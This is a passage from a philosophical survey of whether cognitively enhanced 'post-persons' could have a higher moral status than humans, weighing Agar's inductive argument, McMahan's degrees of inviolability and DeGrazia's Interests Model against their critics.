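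The proposal drew six commentaries in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Why the nuclear option*, Rea objects that Robinson doesn't need a new status to reach her practical conclusions. Rea calls moral status the "nuclear option" of moral theorising because it determines whether we have obligations to a being at all and whether concern for that being takes priority over concern for others. Rea therefore thinks we should use it to explain an obligation only if doing so is principled and necessary. Rea thinks it is neither here, since we can explain our special obligations to pregnant women in other ways. For example, we should give up a bus seat to a pregnant woman because standing is hard on her, and we should do the same for a man with a broken leg.

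The importance of pregnancy for the species doesn't obviously help either. Farmers and midwives also do work that others depend on, and we can owe them gratitude and fair conditions without thinking that they have a higher moral status. The claim that a pregnant woman is more than one individual would explain a higher status more directly, but it raises the same question as the fission-fusion monster. If she counts for more because there are two beings, the fetus must have some moral standing, and Robinson doesn't want her argument to depend on that. If there is only one being, it is unclear why she should count for more than one.

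Other commentators worried about the effects of acting on the proposal. Treating pregnant women better would mean treating other women worse, including those who want to be pregnant but can't be, who are already at a disadvantage. It might also encourage people to value women for their reproductive role, which could lower the status of women as a class. These objections bear more directly on how we should treat people than on whether the second threshold exists. Robinson replied that she found nothing in the commentaries that required her to revise her approach.

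Robinson also suggests that people who haven't been pregnant and given birth may be unable to fully appreciate what she is trying to convey. If so, many of her readers are in a similar position to the one Agar thinks all humans are in with respect to post-persons. But her readers can at least ask people who have been pregnant, whereas there are no post-persons to ask yet.

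## Can we infer that higher statuses exist without being able to describe them?

A weak threshold at personhood leaves room for a higher moral status, but the room may be empty. Agar argues that it probably isn't, even though he thinks humans can't describe what would fill it. His argument has five steps:

1. If the criterion for a higher status is a cognitive capacity, anyone who truly understood the criterion would have the capacity, and so would already have the status. Mere persons therefore can't describe the criterion, even if there is one.
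2. Beings who reason much better than we do are better judges of moral status, so we should defer to them if they are sincere. What matters is whether such beings would recognise a status above personhood.
3. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so there is a vast range of possible ability above ours.
4. Within the small range of mental powers that we know, there are already three statuses: those of rocks, of sentient beings that aren't persons, and of persons.
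5. It is therefore likely that beings with sufficiently superior minds would recognise a fourth.

Agar calls this a "moderately strong inductive argument", meaning that it makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

### Does understanding a criterion require meeting it?

Agar accepts that we sometimes fail to imagine something because it is impossible. Nobody can imagine proving that the square root of 2 is a fraction, and no enhancement would help. So he needs an explanation other than impossibility for why we can't imagine what would make someone a post-person.

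Agar draws a comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A student who can only repeat that arithmetic is incomplete doesn't really understand Gödel's proof. If she did, she could work through its key steps with pencil and paper, however slowly. Agar thinks the same is true of the reasoning that would make someone a post-person. A human who really understood it could do it, and even if she did it haltingly and with many errors, she would be a post-person, though other post-persons might find her dull.

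This is plausible for the reasoning itself, but less so for the criterion. Most people understand the criterion "can work through the key steps of Gödel's proof" without meeting it. Likewise, someone with a poor ear can explain what perfect pitch is, and could test a friend for it with a piano.

Agar's 2013 reply to his commentators suggests a better version. He wrote that if mice understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons have a higher status than mice, they would be capable of practical reasoning, and so would be persons. On this version, we might be able to describe the capacity but not see why it matters. That fits DeGrazia's beings of 2145, whose abilities are easy to describe but don't obviously raise their status.

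Mice are a doubtful guide to our own position, though, because they can't understand criteria at all. A mouse can't understand the criterion for personhood, but it also can't understand the criterion for sentience, which it meets. Humans can understand criteria, and we can often see why an ability we lack is important. A woman deaf from birth can understand why it would be a disaster for a violinist to lose his hearing.

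The claim also fits awkwardly with the idea of a weak threshold. In the earlier numerical example, human persons range from 10 to 30 in practical rationality, and the next threshold is at 60. A human at 28 already has this capacity, so it is unclear why she couldn't understand a criterion that requires more of it. If even a halting performance is enough to make someone a post-person, the criterion seems more like a new kind of reasoning that humans lack entirely. Agar could say that this reasoning becomes possible only when general ability passes 60. But then the new reasoning would raise a being's status, and the extra ability would matter only because it made that reasoning possible.

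Even if this argument can be repaired, it only answers an objection and provides no evidence for post-persons. Agar acknowledges this in his reply, where he accepts that we could be clueless about post-persons whether they are possible or impossible.

### Deferring to better reasoners

Agar thinks we should trust the views of cognitively superior beings about moral status, just as he trusts people who are better at mathematics when they say that 0.99 recurring is identical to 1, though this still seems absurd to him. He appeals to the philosopher Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and had ideal information. Enhanced beings would still make mistakes, but Agar thinks their conclusions are more likely to be right than ours because they would know all the morally relevant facts we know and more.

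David Wasserman doubted that we would have good reason to accept such beings' belief in their own higher status, or that they would be likely to reach it in good faith. He found Agar's view of moral expertise extreme even for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths to discover. Wasserman pointed out that Smith himself appeals only to the gradual agreement people have reached on matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy.

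All of those agreements favoured equality. In *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, Mihailov and Dragomir (2018) borrow Peter Singer's image of reason as an escalator and suggest that it may carry those who use it towards equal concern for all sentient beings. Enhanced reasoners might then raise the status of animals instead of ranking themselves above us. But the history doesn't show that they would, because most of it concerns differences among humans, which a weak threshold also treats as irrelevant. And someone who gave chimpanzees the same moral status as humans could still think that a third kind of being had a higher status than both.

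Neiders objects that mathematics students are in a better position than we would be, because a student can in principle come to follow what her teacher tells her. For example, she can be shown that a third is 0.33 recurring and that three thirds make 1. If Agar is right that post-personhood is beyond us, nobody could ever show us why post-persons rank higher. Neiders also finds it far from clear how we would recognise the beings we were supposed to defer to.

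The new beings might earn our trust by repeatedly persuading us on moral questions that we could follow. But they would have a personal interest in the question of their own status, which could bias them even if they were sincere, as Aristotle may have been when he defended slavery.

Agar argues that we can predict what superior beings would judge and infer from this that higher statuses exist. But there are no such beings to consult yet, so we have to make this prediction with our own unenhanced minds. If we predict that they would declare all persons equal, the duty to defer commits us to equality instead. Agar therefore still needs evidence about which judgment they would make.

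Mihailov and Dragomir add that the argument presupposes moral realism. If moral statuses are conventions, enhanced beings will have a higher status only if we grant it, and superior reasoning could not reveal that they already had it.

### How much room is there above us?

Agar thinks knowledge of English has an upper limit, because nobody could do better than to know every word and rule that its speakers collectively know. He thinks mathematical ability has no such limit, since there are almost certainly mathematical truths that no human could grasp. He considers practical reasoning more like mathematics, because logic, abstraction and memory can always improve.

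Mihailov and Dragomir dispute the use of English as an example of an ability with a limit. Many native speakers have mastered its vocabulary and grammar as well as Shakespeare did, but he could do far more with it. They suggest draughts as a better example, since computers have solved the game and nobody can improve on perfect play.

Neiders thinks practical reasoning may have a limit too. When a doctor prescribes a drug for a well-studied condition, there may be a best choice given the patient's values, and a doctor who reliably makes it can't do better. Deciding whether to move to another city is harder, because more values are involved and fewer facts are available. Knowing more facts would help Neiders decide better, but he isn't sure it would make him a better reasoner.

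Agar can concede some of this, because he only needs any limit on practical reasoning to be far above the human range. A being that found the best choice in thousands of cases that baffle us would reason much better than we do, even if it couldn't improve on the doctor's prescription.

Agar acknowledges that even if improvement has no limit, superior beings might not recognise any degree of it as bringing a higher moral status. He prefers the hypothesis that they would, because we already know of three statuses.

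### Counting the known statuses

Agar gives rocks a moral status of zero, rather than none, because a choice between a rock and a person has a clear answer, which is to sacrifice the rock. If someone told you to choose between a person and the concept of roundness, you would have trouble working out what they were asking, so Agar concludes that roundness has no moral status.

Mihailov and Dragomir reply that a clear instruction doesn't give a rock a moral status. A rock has no interests, so we can speak of saving or sacrificing it only as a metaphor. If we save jewellery from a fire, we do it because somebody values it. They accuse Agar of inflating his evidence.

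Whether zero counts as a status depends partly on how we define "status". The induction depends on how often we have found status rising with mental capacity. If we count rocks, it has risen twice, from the rock to the cat and from the cat to the person, but otherwise it has risen only once, which isn't enough to show a trend.

Even the two steps don't form an obvious series. Neiders, drawing on Wasserman and another of Agar's commentators, Michael Hauskeller, points out that a cat outranks a rock because it can feel. A person supposedly outranks a cat because of a completely different capacity, such as accountability, and not because the person feels more. If the pattern continued, the next rise would come from another new capacity, such as Schwitzgebel's unknown property Z, and not from an enormous improvement in practical reasoning.

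Agar could accept this and still say that some higher status is likely. But the vast range of possible improvements in practical reasoning would then give his conclusion little support, because even very large improvements might never produce the new capacity. We have no idea how many other capacities could affect status, or whether cognitive enhancement would produce any of them.

How many moral statuses we count also depends on which moral theory we accept. On the Interests Model, all sentient beings have the same status, so a person's status is no higher than a cat's. Kagan's six levels would give Agar more cases to infer from, but they are partly a concession to human limitations. Philosophers would have to settle much of what they disagree about before they could count moral statuses, whereas astronomers can agree on how many planets they have seen without agreeing on how planets form.

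### Extraterrestrials and small samples

Agar compares his argument to one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. We know of intelligent life on only one planet, but its evolution here shows that it is compatible with the laws of nature, and there are many billions of other planets. He considers his own argument stronger because it extrapolates from three observed statuses rather than one planet.

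Mihailov and Dragomir think it is much weaker. The argument about extraterrestrials can rely on one case because we know from physics and biology that the conditions for life on Earth could occur elsewhere. Without such a theory, an induction needs many cases. We have seen so many lobsters turn red in boiling water that we can expect the next one to do the same, even if we don't know why. Three lobsters would be poor evidence, because we can't tell a stable pattern from a coincidence with so few cases.

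A good theory can even outweigh a large number of cases. People have often knocked pencil boxes and piggy banks together with no interesting result, but physicists didn't expect the same when they collided subatomic particles. Nobody has a comparable theory of which cognitive functions raise moral status, or why. In a 2014 book, Agar likened higher statuses to space-time singularities, whose existence we can infer without observing them directly. But physicists infer singularities from general relativity, and we have no such theory from which to infer higher statuses.

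Mihailov and Dragomir also deny that Agar's argument is a proper induction. They say induction goes from some instances of a type to further instances of the same type, as when we infer tomorrow's sunrise from past ones, whereas post-persons would be a new type. This definition seems too strict, since Dmitri Mendeleev successfully predicted several unknown chemical elements from the ones he knew. But Mendeleev had dozens of elements whose properties recurred in a regular order.

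A weaker kind of induction is possible when the types form a uniform series. Suppose we knew that the mental capacities of *Homo erectus* gave it one moral status and that the greater capacities of *Homo sapiens* gave it a higher one. We could then infer with more confidence that another large improvement would raise moral status again. We have no such evidence, and the difference between feeling and reasoning counts against treating the known statuses as a uniform series.

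They conclude that induction can't replace the description Buchanan asked for. Hauskeller had already denied that we have sufficient grounds to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher status. He regards talk of moral status as mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. If he is right, a status whose basis nobody can name doesn't refer to any difference that we know of. Sparrow was more impressed by the induction, but an indirect argument matters less to him because he thinks we can conceive of post-persons fairly easily.

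### A series that could end at accountability

If Buchanan is right that there is no status above that of accountable beings, we would expect to find only rocks, sentient animals and persons. We would expect to find the same three if Agar is right, because on his account we couldn't describe a higher status.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Bayes's theorem puts this as follows:

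odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if a higher status exists ÷ probability of the evidence if none exists)

If we were equally likely to find these three statuses whether or not a higher one exists, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave post-persons a one in ten chance before considering rocks and cats should still give them the same chance afterwards.

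Agar could answer that finding as many as three statuses in so small a range suggests there are more, just as a driver who passes three petrol stations in the first mile can reasonably expect others further along the road. But this inference fails if there is a reason for the series to stop. The minimum ages for American public office rise in steps to 35, but it would be wrong to infer that a higher office opens at 40, because no office is above the presidency. Buchanan's argument from accountability, if it succeeds, gives a similar reason for moral status to stop rising at personhood.

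Douglas has a different reason for doubting that moral status stops rising at the human level. In a passage that Neiders quotes, he writes that it would be "a surprising good fortune for humanity" if the threshold for maximum moral status lay just below the mental capacity of ordinary adults. The scale of mental capacity is immense, so it would be odd if status stopped rising just below our place on it. This argument doesn't depend on counting rocks, and it is arguably better than the induction.

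Buchanan's view could explain the coincidence. Only beings who can give and heed reasons can ask who has the highest status. If accountability is the last threshold, everyone who asks has already crossed it, and the first species to ask may well have crossed it recently. Our position is therefore less surprising if Buchanan is right, but this explanation can't show that he is, because it assumes that accountability is the last threshold.

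We therefore can't assess the induction separately from the dispute over thresholds. If personhood is a strong threshold, no status is higher than ours, even if there are many below it and a being could reason far better than we do. Someone who accepts Buchanan's argument has a reason to expect the series of statuses to end with ours, but anyone who sees no reason for it to end there may find the known cases mildly suggestive of a higher one.

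Even if the three known statuses make a fourth likely, they do not show how far the series continues. Terrill distinguishes three possibilities: the ceiling of moral status is at personhood, it is somewhere higher, or there is no ceiling. Post-persons could argue in the same way from four statuses to a fifth. If there is a ceiling anywhere, beings who had reached it would have more cases to reason from than we do, and this argument would lead them to the wrong conclusion.

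## What could humans lose if beings of higher status existed?

If personhood is only a weak threshold and post-persons exist, humans might still seem to have nothing to fear, because persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them to benefit others. If this protection is already complete, post-persons can't have more of it, so it is hard to see how their status could be higher than ours. Agar counts this as one of three obstacles to believing in a higher status, along with the logic of thresholds and the difficulty of describing the criteria for it.

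Inviolability limits what others may do to a being, but it doesn't determine whom a rescuer should save first. A lifeboat crew that picks up post-persons before humans doesn't sacrifice anybody. So post-persons could have priority over us in a rescue even if everyone's protection from sacrifice were absolute.

### Degrees of inviolability

McMahan replies that nobody's protection from sacrifice is absolute. Most people who think intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong would accept it if it were the only way to stop the murder of a very large number of others. Agar gives the example of a nuclear reactor that will destroy a nearby town unless someone sacrifices a few of the plant's workers. If saving enough lives can justify overriding a person's protection, then protection comes in degrees, and some other being could have more of it than we do.

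McMahan also argues that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. Someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the stakes has to say that preventing a catastrophe could justify an act that falls just short of torture, but that preventing a far worse catastrophe could never justify the mildest torture, which is only very slightly worse for the victim. This argument resembles the arbitrariness objection to thresholds of moral status, which is awkward for McMahan because he suggests that post-persons might all be above a second threshold. It is less awkward if crossing that threshold makes only a modest difference.

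In McMahan's view, most people really believe that everyone is violable, but to very different degrees. They think a slightly tastier meal is reason enough to kill an animal, but that only preventing a much greater harm to many other people could justify killing an innocent adult.

### A thousand lives for one

McMahan stipulates that killing one innocent person is permissible if nothing else would prevent the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. He finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 post-persons would also justify killing one mere person. But justifying the killing of one post-person might require saving more than 1,000 mere persons, perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000.

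Suppose the right numbers are 900 and 2,000. Saving a post-person then counts as much as saving about 1.11 mere persons (1,000 ÷ 900). McMahan doesn't say how many post-persons one would have to save to justify killing another, but if the same rate applies, the answer is 1,800 (2,000 × 0.9).

| | Mere persons saved | Post-persons saved |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to justify killing one mere person | 1,000 | 900 |
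| Needed to justify killing one post-person | 2,000 | 1,800 |

A being's status could affect its protection from sacrifice and its claim to rescue to different degrees. In this example, a post-person has twice as much protection as a mere person but only a slightly stronger claim to rescue.

Humans would not lose any protection against being sacrificed for other humans, since it would still take 1,000 human lives to justify killing one human. But saving 900 post-persons would also justify it, although saving 900 humans would not. Humans would also be more likely to be chosen as victims. Suppose that five humans and five post-persons work at the reactor, and one of the ten has to die to save a town of 5,000. If they all had the same status, a fair lottery would give each a one in ten chance of dying. If post-persons are less violable, the victim should presumably be a human, which doubles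 each human's risk to one in five.

Gray thinks post-persons should be the first to be sacrificed. On his account, moral status depends on vulnerability, and radically enhanced beings would be less vulnerable than us because technology would probably let them control their moods directly and dampen their pain. They would therefore have a lower status. But, as with Lovering's quasigod, this seems to be a difference in what is at stake for them rather than in status.

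McMahan's numbers also partly reflect how much each individual stands to lose. He supposes that post-persons would live longer than us and be capable of much greater well-being, so saving 900 of them might preserve as much good life as saving 1,000 humans. The second row is harder to explain this way. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, observes that people don't think it is less wrong to murder someone aged 50 than someone aged 30, even though the younger victim usually loses far more. If the wrongness of killing a person doesn't depend on how much the victim loses, a post-person's longer and better life can't explain why it takes 2,000 human lives to justify killing one, but a difference in status could.

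### Emergencies and opportunities

A supreme emergency is a situation in which sacrificing someone is necessary to prevent a very great number of deaths. Agar thinks that if humans became more liable to be sacrificed only in supreme emergencies, they might not lose very much, because such emergencies are rare. Humans might even consider the extra risk a fair exchange for the scientific progress that post-persons would bring.

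He is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone is the best way to secure a large benefit. People take such opportunities with animals all the time, when they eat them or use them in lethal experiments. But they don't think a large benefit justifies sacrificing a person. For instance, strict rules protect human subjects in medical research, and they seem right even when breaking them might lead to great advances.

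If post-persons could permissibly treat us as we treat animals, they might have many uses for us. Medical researchers use monkeys because monkeys are closely related to humans. If post-persons had descended from humans and suffered from diseases of their own, humans might be the ideal research subjects. Post-persons might also find uses for us that we can't foresee, just as humans have found uses for many things that apes ignore. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into material for thought, and points out that this could include human brains and bodies.

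Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as humans deserve, so any sacrifices they imposed would be morally justified. The loss to humans is that they would become more liable to permissible harm, which Douglas calls a "meta-harm". Someone could suffer a meta-harm without suffering the harm itself. For example, a tenant is worse off if her landlord gains the right to evict her at a day's notice, even if he never uses it.

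*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* gives political exclusion as an example of a meta-harm that can occur without anyone's death. If enhanced beings developed the kind of cooperation that Buchanan imagined, which would be too demanding for us to join, they might have a right to exclude us, as adults exclude children.

The line between emergencies and opportunities is not very clear. Agar treats medical research as an opportunity, but a new treatment can prevent thousands of deaths, just as sacrificing the workers at the reactor would. If it is permissible to kill one person to save 1,000 from murder, it is not obvious why it would be wrong to kill one in an experiment that saved 1,000 from disease. Part of the reason may be that experiments often fail, whereas the reactor will certainly destroy the town. But post-persons might predict the results of experiments very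 reliably. If so, they could have good reasons to sacrifice humans much more often, even if they only did so to save lives.

### Two reasons why persons might be protected

Whether post-persons may sacrifice humans for their own benefit depends on why humans may not do the same to each other. Agar considers two explanations. According to the first, persons are protected from being sacrificed because they are capable of practical reason. This capacity is non-relational, because whether someone has it doesn't depend on who else exists. Humans would still have it if post-persons were created, so they would keep their protection.

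According to the second explanation, persons have this protection because nobody else involved has a higher status. This is a relational property, like being the tallest person in the room, so you can lose it without changing. If post-persons existed, humans would no longer have the highest status, and it could become permissible to sacrifice humans for large benefits to post-persons.

McMahan's 2021 chapter illustrates the difference with the case of a 20-year-old woman who will die unless she receives an organ transplant within 12 hours. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig, which would otherwise live for another ten years, or from a dying man who has only a few days left and refuses to donate it. The man has less to lose than the pig, and his organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, because the man's nature entitles him to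 a kind of respect that the pig isn't owed.

Now suppose the patient is a post-person and there is no pig. On the first explanation, killing the man would be just as wrong as before, since he can still reason and still refuses. On the second, he no longer has the protection of having the highest status, and the surgeons might be justified in killing him, as they were in killing the pig.

Agar argues for the second explanation by induction. We may feed carrots to rabbits, and we find it acceptable to conduct painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to develop treatments for humans. In both cases, it seems permissible to sacrifice something with a lower status to benefit something with a higher one. Agar infers that it should also be permissible to sacrifice mere persons to benefit post-persons.

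The carrot example provides little support, because a carrot doesn't count morally in its own right and so has no protection for the rabbit's higher status to override. The monkeys are a better example, but they can't help us choose between the two explanations, since both imply that monkeys lack the protection that persons have. On the first explanation, they lack it because they can't engage in practical reasoning, and on the second, because humans outrank them.

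To choose between them, we need a case where the beings with the highest status involved can't reason. Suppose a vet gives a few monkeys a fatal disease to develop a vaccine for other monkeys. Nobody with a higher status stands to gain or lose, so if having the highest status were enough for protection, this experiment would be as wrong as doing the same to humans. Most people who accept experiments on animals would probably disagree. *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a view he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows us to sacrifice an animal for the greater benefit of people or other animals, but prohibits sacrificing people for the benefit of others. On this view, an animal doesn't gain a person's protection just because no people are involved.

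Agar could reply that protection requires both the capacity to reason and the highest status. This fits what most people believe about the vet's experiment, because the monkeys can't reason. But then no example involving animals can support the second requirement, since animals all fail the first. To test the second requirement directly, we would need a case in which beings who can reason have a lower status than someone else, and we have never encountered one.

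Agar also considers Kant's idea that persons have incomparable value, which seems to support the first explanation. He answers that Kant's conclusions could be right for mere persons and beings of equal or lower status, and that we would need to revise them only if post-persons were involved. This shows that the second explanation is compatible with what Kant says about ordinary cases, but doesn't give us a reason to accept that explanation.

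### How much of our treatment of animals is justified?

Agar's induction also depends on which uses of animals are permissible, and the many people who find them acceptable may be wrong. Kagan and McMahan both believe in differences of moral status, but neither thinks that a higher status justifies most of what people do to animals. Kagan believes that animals have a lower status than people, yet calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". McMahan considers the difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat trivial.

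Nozick imagines that you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place where you can do it, so swinging the bat would smash the cow's skull. You don't want to hurt the cow, but no other exercise is quite as much fun. If the extra fun doesn't justify killing the cow, it is hard to see why the extra pleasure of eating beef would. Nozick concludes that Americans shouldn't eat animals for the benefits they currently gain from it.

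Douglas makes a similar point against Agar. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, but people often mistreat animals. So to predict how humans would fare, we should ask how animals would fare if people treated them only in morally justified ways, not how they actually fare. Animals would probably fare much better than they do now, although how much better depends on what morality requires of us.

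Some sacrifices of animals might still be permissible. McMahan would kill the pig to save the woman, and one can condemn factory farming while accepting a few experiments that are likely to save many lives. If these are the only justified uses of animals, and post-persons stood in a similar relationship to humans, they could permissibly sacrifice us to save their lives, but not for pleasure or convenience. Humans would still have a good deal to lose, but much less than if post-persons could treat us as people now treat animals.

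Even the view Nozick describes may give animals too little protection. He imagines that people are "utility devourers", who always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses. The view would then almost always allow the sacrifice, which he thinks might make animals too subordinate to people. Post-persons might be utility devourers with respect to us, if their lives were so rich that even their minor projects produced enormous benefits. If it would be wrong to treat animals as entirely at our disposal because we gain more than they lose, it would presumably also be wrong for post-persons to treat humans this way.

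### Would a small difference in status matter?

If humans had full protection only because they had the highest status, they would lose that protection as soon as any being had a slightly higher status. A post-person whose status was one per cent higher than ours could then permissibly use us in lethal experiments, which is hard to believe. A more plausible version of the second explanation is that humans lose more protection the further post-persons are above them, so we need to know how large the gap would be.

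Agar reports Douglas's suggestion that the difference in status might be real but small. Morality might then require us to distinguish between mere persons and post-persons only in supreme emergencies. The reactor crew would have to choose a mere person to die, but a medical researcher would have to treat both kinds of person alike. This fits McMahan's numbers quite well. Although he imagines an enormous gap in capacity, he thinks it might take saving 900 or 950 post-persons to justify killing one of us, and he doesn't suggest that post-persons could kill us for minor benefits such as a better meal.

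The first of Agar's two reasons for expecting a larger gap is another induction. The gaps between rocks and sentient animals, and between sentient animals and persons, make a big difference to how we may treat each of them, and not only in emergencies. But a rock doesn't count at all and a cat counts for something, so the gap between them is a poor guide to the gap between two beings who both count for a great deal. That leaves only the gap between animals and persons, and its size is disputed. Kagan thinks that animals count for far more than we usually acknowledge, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a moderate discontinuity view, which implies that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference. If we overestimate how far we are above animals, we should also expect post-persons to be less far above us.

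Agar's second reason is that weak thresholds, unlike a continuous rise in status, put beings with a wide range of capacities on the same level. He concludes that how we should treat beings in one range is likely to differ greatly from how we should treat beings in the next. He returns to the Spanish school, where the best introductory student and the weakest intermediate student may be almost equally good at Spanish but have very different lessons.

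But the width of a range doesn't determine how much status rises where the range ends. In the United States, the 35 per cent band of federal income tax covers several hundred thousand dollars of income, but the rate in the next band is only 37 per cent. Similarly, all beings between 10 and 60 on the earlier scale of capacity could have the same moral status, and those above 60 only a slightly higher one.

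The school is different because a teacher has to give the whole class the same lesson, and will usually aim it at a typical student. When each class covers a wide range of students, the typical student in one class is far from the typical student in the next, so the lessons differ a lot. Agar's conclusion would follow if moral status worked like this, with every being in a range having the status appropriate to the middle of that range. Suppose one range runs from 10 to 60 and the next from 60 to 110. Their midpoints, 35 and 85, are 50 points apart. If the ranges were half as wide, their midpoints would be 25 points apart.

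Agar's definition of a weak threshold doesn't imply that status depends on the middle of a range, though. That would also be a strange view for him to hold. No human in the example has a capacity above 30, so every human's status would depend on a level of capacity that no human has. Agar therefore needs a separate argument to show that the gap would be large.

Status might also matter more for some harms than for others, so the gap may have no single size. McMahan thinks it is much less wrong to kill a cow than a person, but finds it hard to believe that a cow's suffering matters much less than the same suffering in a person. He recalls pain from kidney stones so extreme that it drove out all other thoughts, and imagines a dog or chimpanzee in almost the same state. If a stranger could help only one of them and tossed a coin to decide, McMahan could complain that the stranger should have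 been partial to a fellow human, or that the pain was stopping him from doing more valuable things. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

He isn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion, because he sees no fundamental difference between reasons not to kill and reasons not to cause suffering. If status affects how wrong it is to kill a being, it should presumably also affect, to some extent, how wrong it is to hurt that being. He therefore leans towards thinking that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's, but not much less.

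If the same is true of humans and post-persons, humans could lose much of their protection against being killed but keep most of their protection against pain. A human with kidney stones would have almost as strong a claim to the last dose of morphine as a post-person in equal pain, even if surgeons could justifiably kill the human painlessly to save the post-person's life.

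## Would a strong threshold keep humans from losing out?

If personhood is a strong threshold, there can be no post-persons. But enhanced beings could still live longer, think faster and feel more than we do. Even with the same moral status as us, they might have stronger claims to medicine, money or political power.

### Two reasons for giving one being priority

Douglas gives two reasons why others might owe one being more than another. Its interests may count for more, which is what having a higher moral status means, or it may have more interests or stronger ones. For example, a hospital treats a man with a burst appendix before a man with a sprained wrist because the first man has more at stake, not because he has a higher status.

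A strong threshold rules out only one reason humans might lose out to enhanced beings, namely that humans have a lower moral status. People might fear that hospitals would one day be right to deny humans the most basic treatments to provide sophisticated ones for enhanced beings. Douglas points out that this could happen even if everyone had the same status, as long as the enhanced beings had enough at stake.

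To see when status would make a difference, suppose that a human and an enhanced being both need the last dose of a drug, and that the strength of each one's claim is what they stand to gain multiplied by their moral status. Humans have a status of 1. The enhanced being also has a status of 1 if the threshold at personhood is strong, but if the threshold is weak, the enhanced being is a post-person with a status of 1.5.

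| Human's gain | Enhanced being's gain | Claims with a strong threshold (human : enhanced) | Claims with a weak threshold (human : enhanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 : 40 | 10 : 60 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 : 8 | 10 : 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 : 5 | 10 : 7.5 |

The kind of threshold affects who gets the drug only in the middle row. With these numbers, the human would miss out on the drug because of the enhanced being's higher status only if the human stood to gain more than the enhanced being, but less than 1.5 times as much. If enhanced beings usually stood to gain several times as much as humans, they would nearly always have priority, whatever their status.

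Douglas expects that the beings DeGrazia imagines in 2145 would have many more interests than us, and significantly stronger ones. But perhaps only some of their interests would be stronger. Someone with superb memory and a dozen languages might lose more than we would by dying young, but those abilities wouldn't make a toothache hurt more. So enhanced beings with the same status as us might have a much stronger claim than we do to a drug that extends life, but no stronger claim to a painkiller.

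### Equals in a lifeboat

DeGrazia's Interests Model sets a strong threshold, though a very low one. It holds that all sentient beings have the same moral status because they all have interests and a welfare that they experience. No capacity beyond sentience raises a being's status.

DeGrazia claims four advantages for this model. It easily explains why cruelty to animals is wrong. It can't be accused of relying on intuitions distorted by self-serving bias. It doesn't give a lower status to humans who lack the capacities of persons, such as newborn babies. And it doesn't imply that enhanced beings would outrank us. DeGrazia thinks the Respect Model, which ranks persons above other sentient beings, shares only the first of these advantages.

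The difficulty for the Interests Model is explaining why we should often put people before animals. DeGrazia considers a lifeboat that holds four people and a dog and will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Almost everyone, including people who campaign for animals, agrees that it should be the dog. DeGrazia explains this by arguing that the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would. This explanation doesn't require the dog to have a lower status.

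In another of DeGrazia's cases, rats carrying a dangerous disease get into a house where two small children live, and the parent can't find a safe way to remove the rats alive. The parent is permitted to kill them as painlessly as possible, but this too has an explanation that doesn't involve status, since the rats are invading the house and threatening the family. DeGrazia is inclined to think such explanations will always be available, but he regards the question as wide open.

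If the lifeboat instead held four enhanced beings and a human, and each of the four would lose far more by dying than the human would, DeGrazia's explanation for sacrificing the dog would seem to apply to the human as well. She would then be sacrificed even though she had the same moral status as the others.

The human in the lifeboat might do better if the strong threshold were at personhood and brought a strong right to life. As DeGrazia describes the Respect Model, an old, cheerless and unproductive person has as strong a right to life as a young, cheerful and productive one. If the passengers were a man of 90 and four people of 20, the four could not throw him out just because he had the fewest years left. They would presumably have to draw lots. If the human has the same right, she should face a one in five chance of death instead of certain death.

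Under the Interests Model, status alone can't make humans nearly inviolable, because rats have the same status and would then be nearly inviolable too. Any extra protection for humans must come from something else about them, and enhanced beings may have more of that. DeGrazia does allow for one protection, respect for autonomy, that needn't depend on how humans compare with other beings. It applies to any being with a developed capacity to make its own decisions, so enhanced beings would still need a good reason to overrule a human for her own good.

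### Wanting the threshold to be strong

DeGrazia sees it as an advantage of the Interests Model that it implies enhanced beings would not outrank us. Douglas, who is sympathetic to the model on other grounds, argues that this is not an advantage. It would be bad for us if enhanced beings had a higher status, so we would prefer that they did not. But that preference is not evidence about what their status would be, just as a patient's hope that a lump is harmless is not evidence that it is.

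The objection is awkward for DeGrazia because he also claims that his model avoids self-serving bias. Anyone who adopts the model partly because it keeps humans from ranking below other beings can be accused of that bias.

DeGrazia could reply that a gap in status between us and enhanced beings would be bad from an impartial point of view, and not only for humans. Douglas doubts this. If a human has a higher status than a dog, some property of the human justifies the difference. Likewise, if enhanced beings had a higher status than us, some property of theirs would justify the gap, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with a justified gap. Even if the gap would be impartially bad, that wouldn't show that it couldn't exist, just as the badness of an asteroid hitting a city doesn't make a collision less likely.

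Douglas's objection also applies to people who accept a strong threshold at personhood because it would protect humans from any future beings. It doesn't apply to Buchanan's argument from accountability, whose strength doesn't depend on whether humans benefit from its conclusion. Still, the threshold is just below human abilities, which is where humans would put the highest threshold if they wanted to flatter themselves. This is a reason to examine arguments for it carefully, but it doesn't show that they fail.

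### Bridge players and Go Fish players

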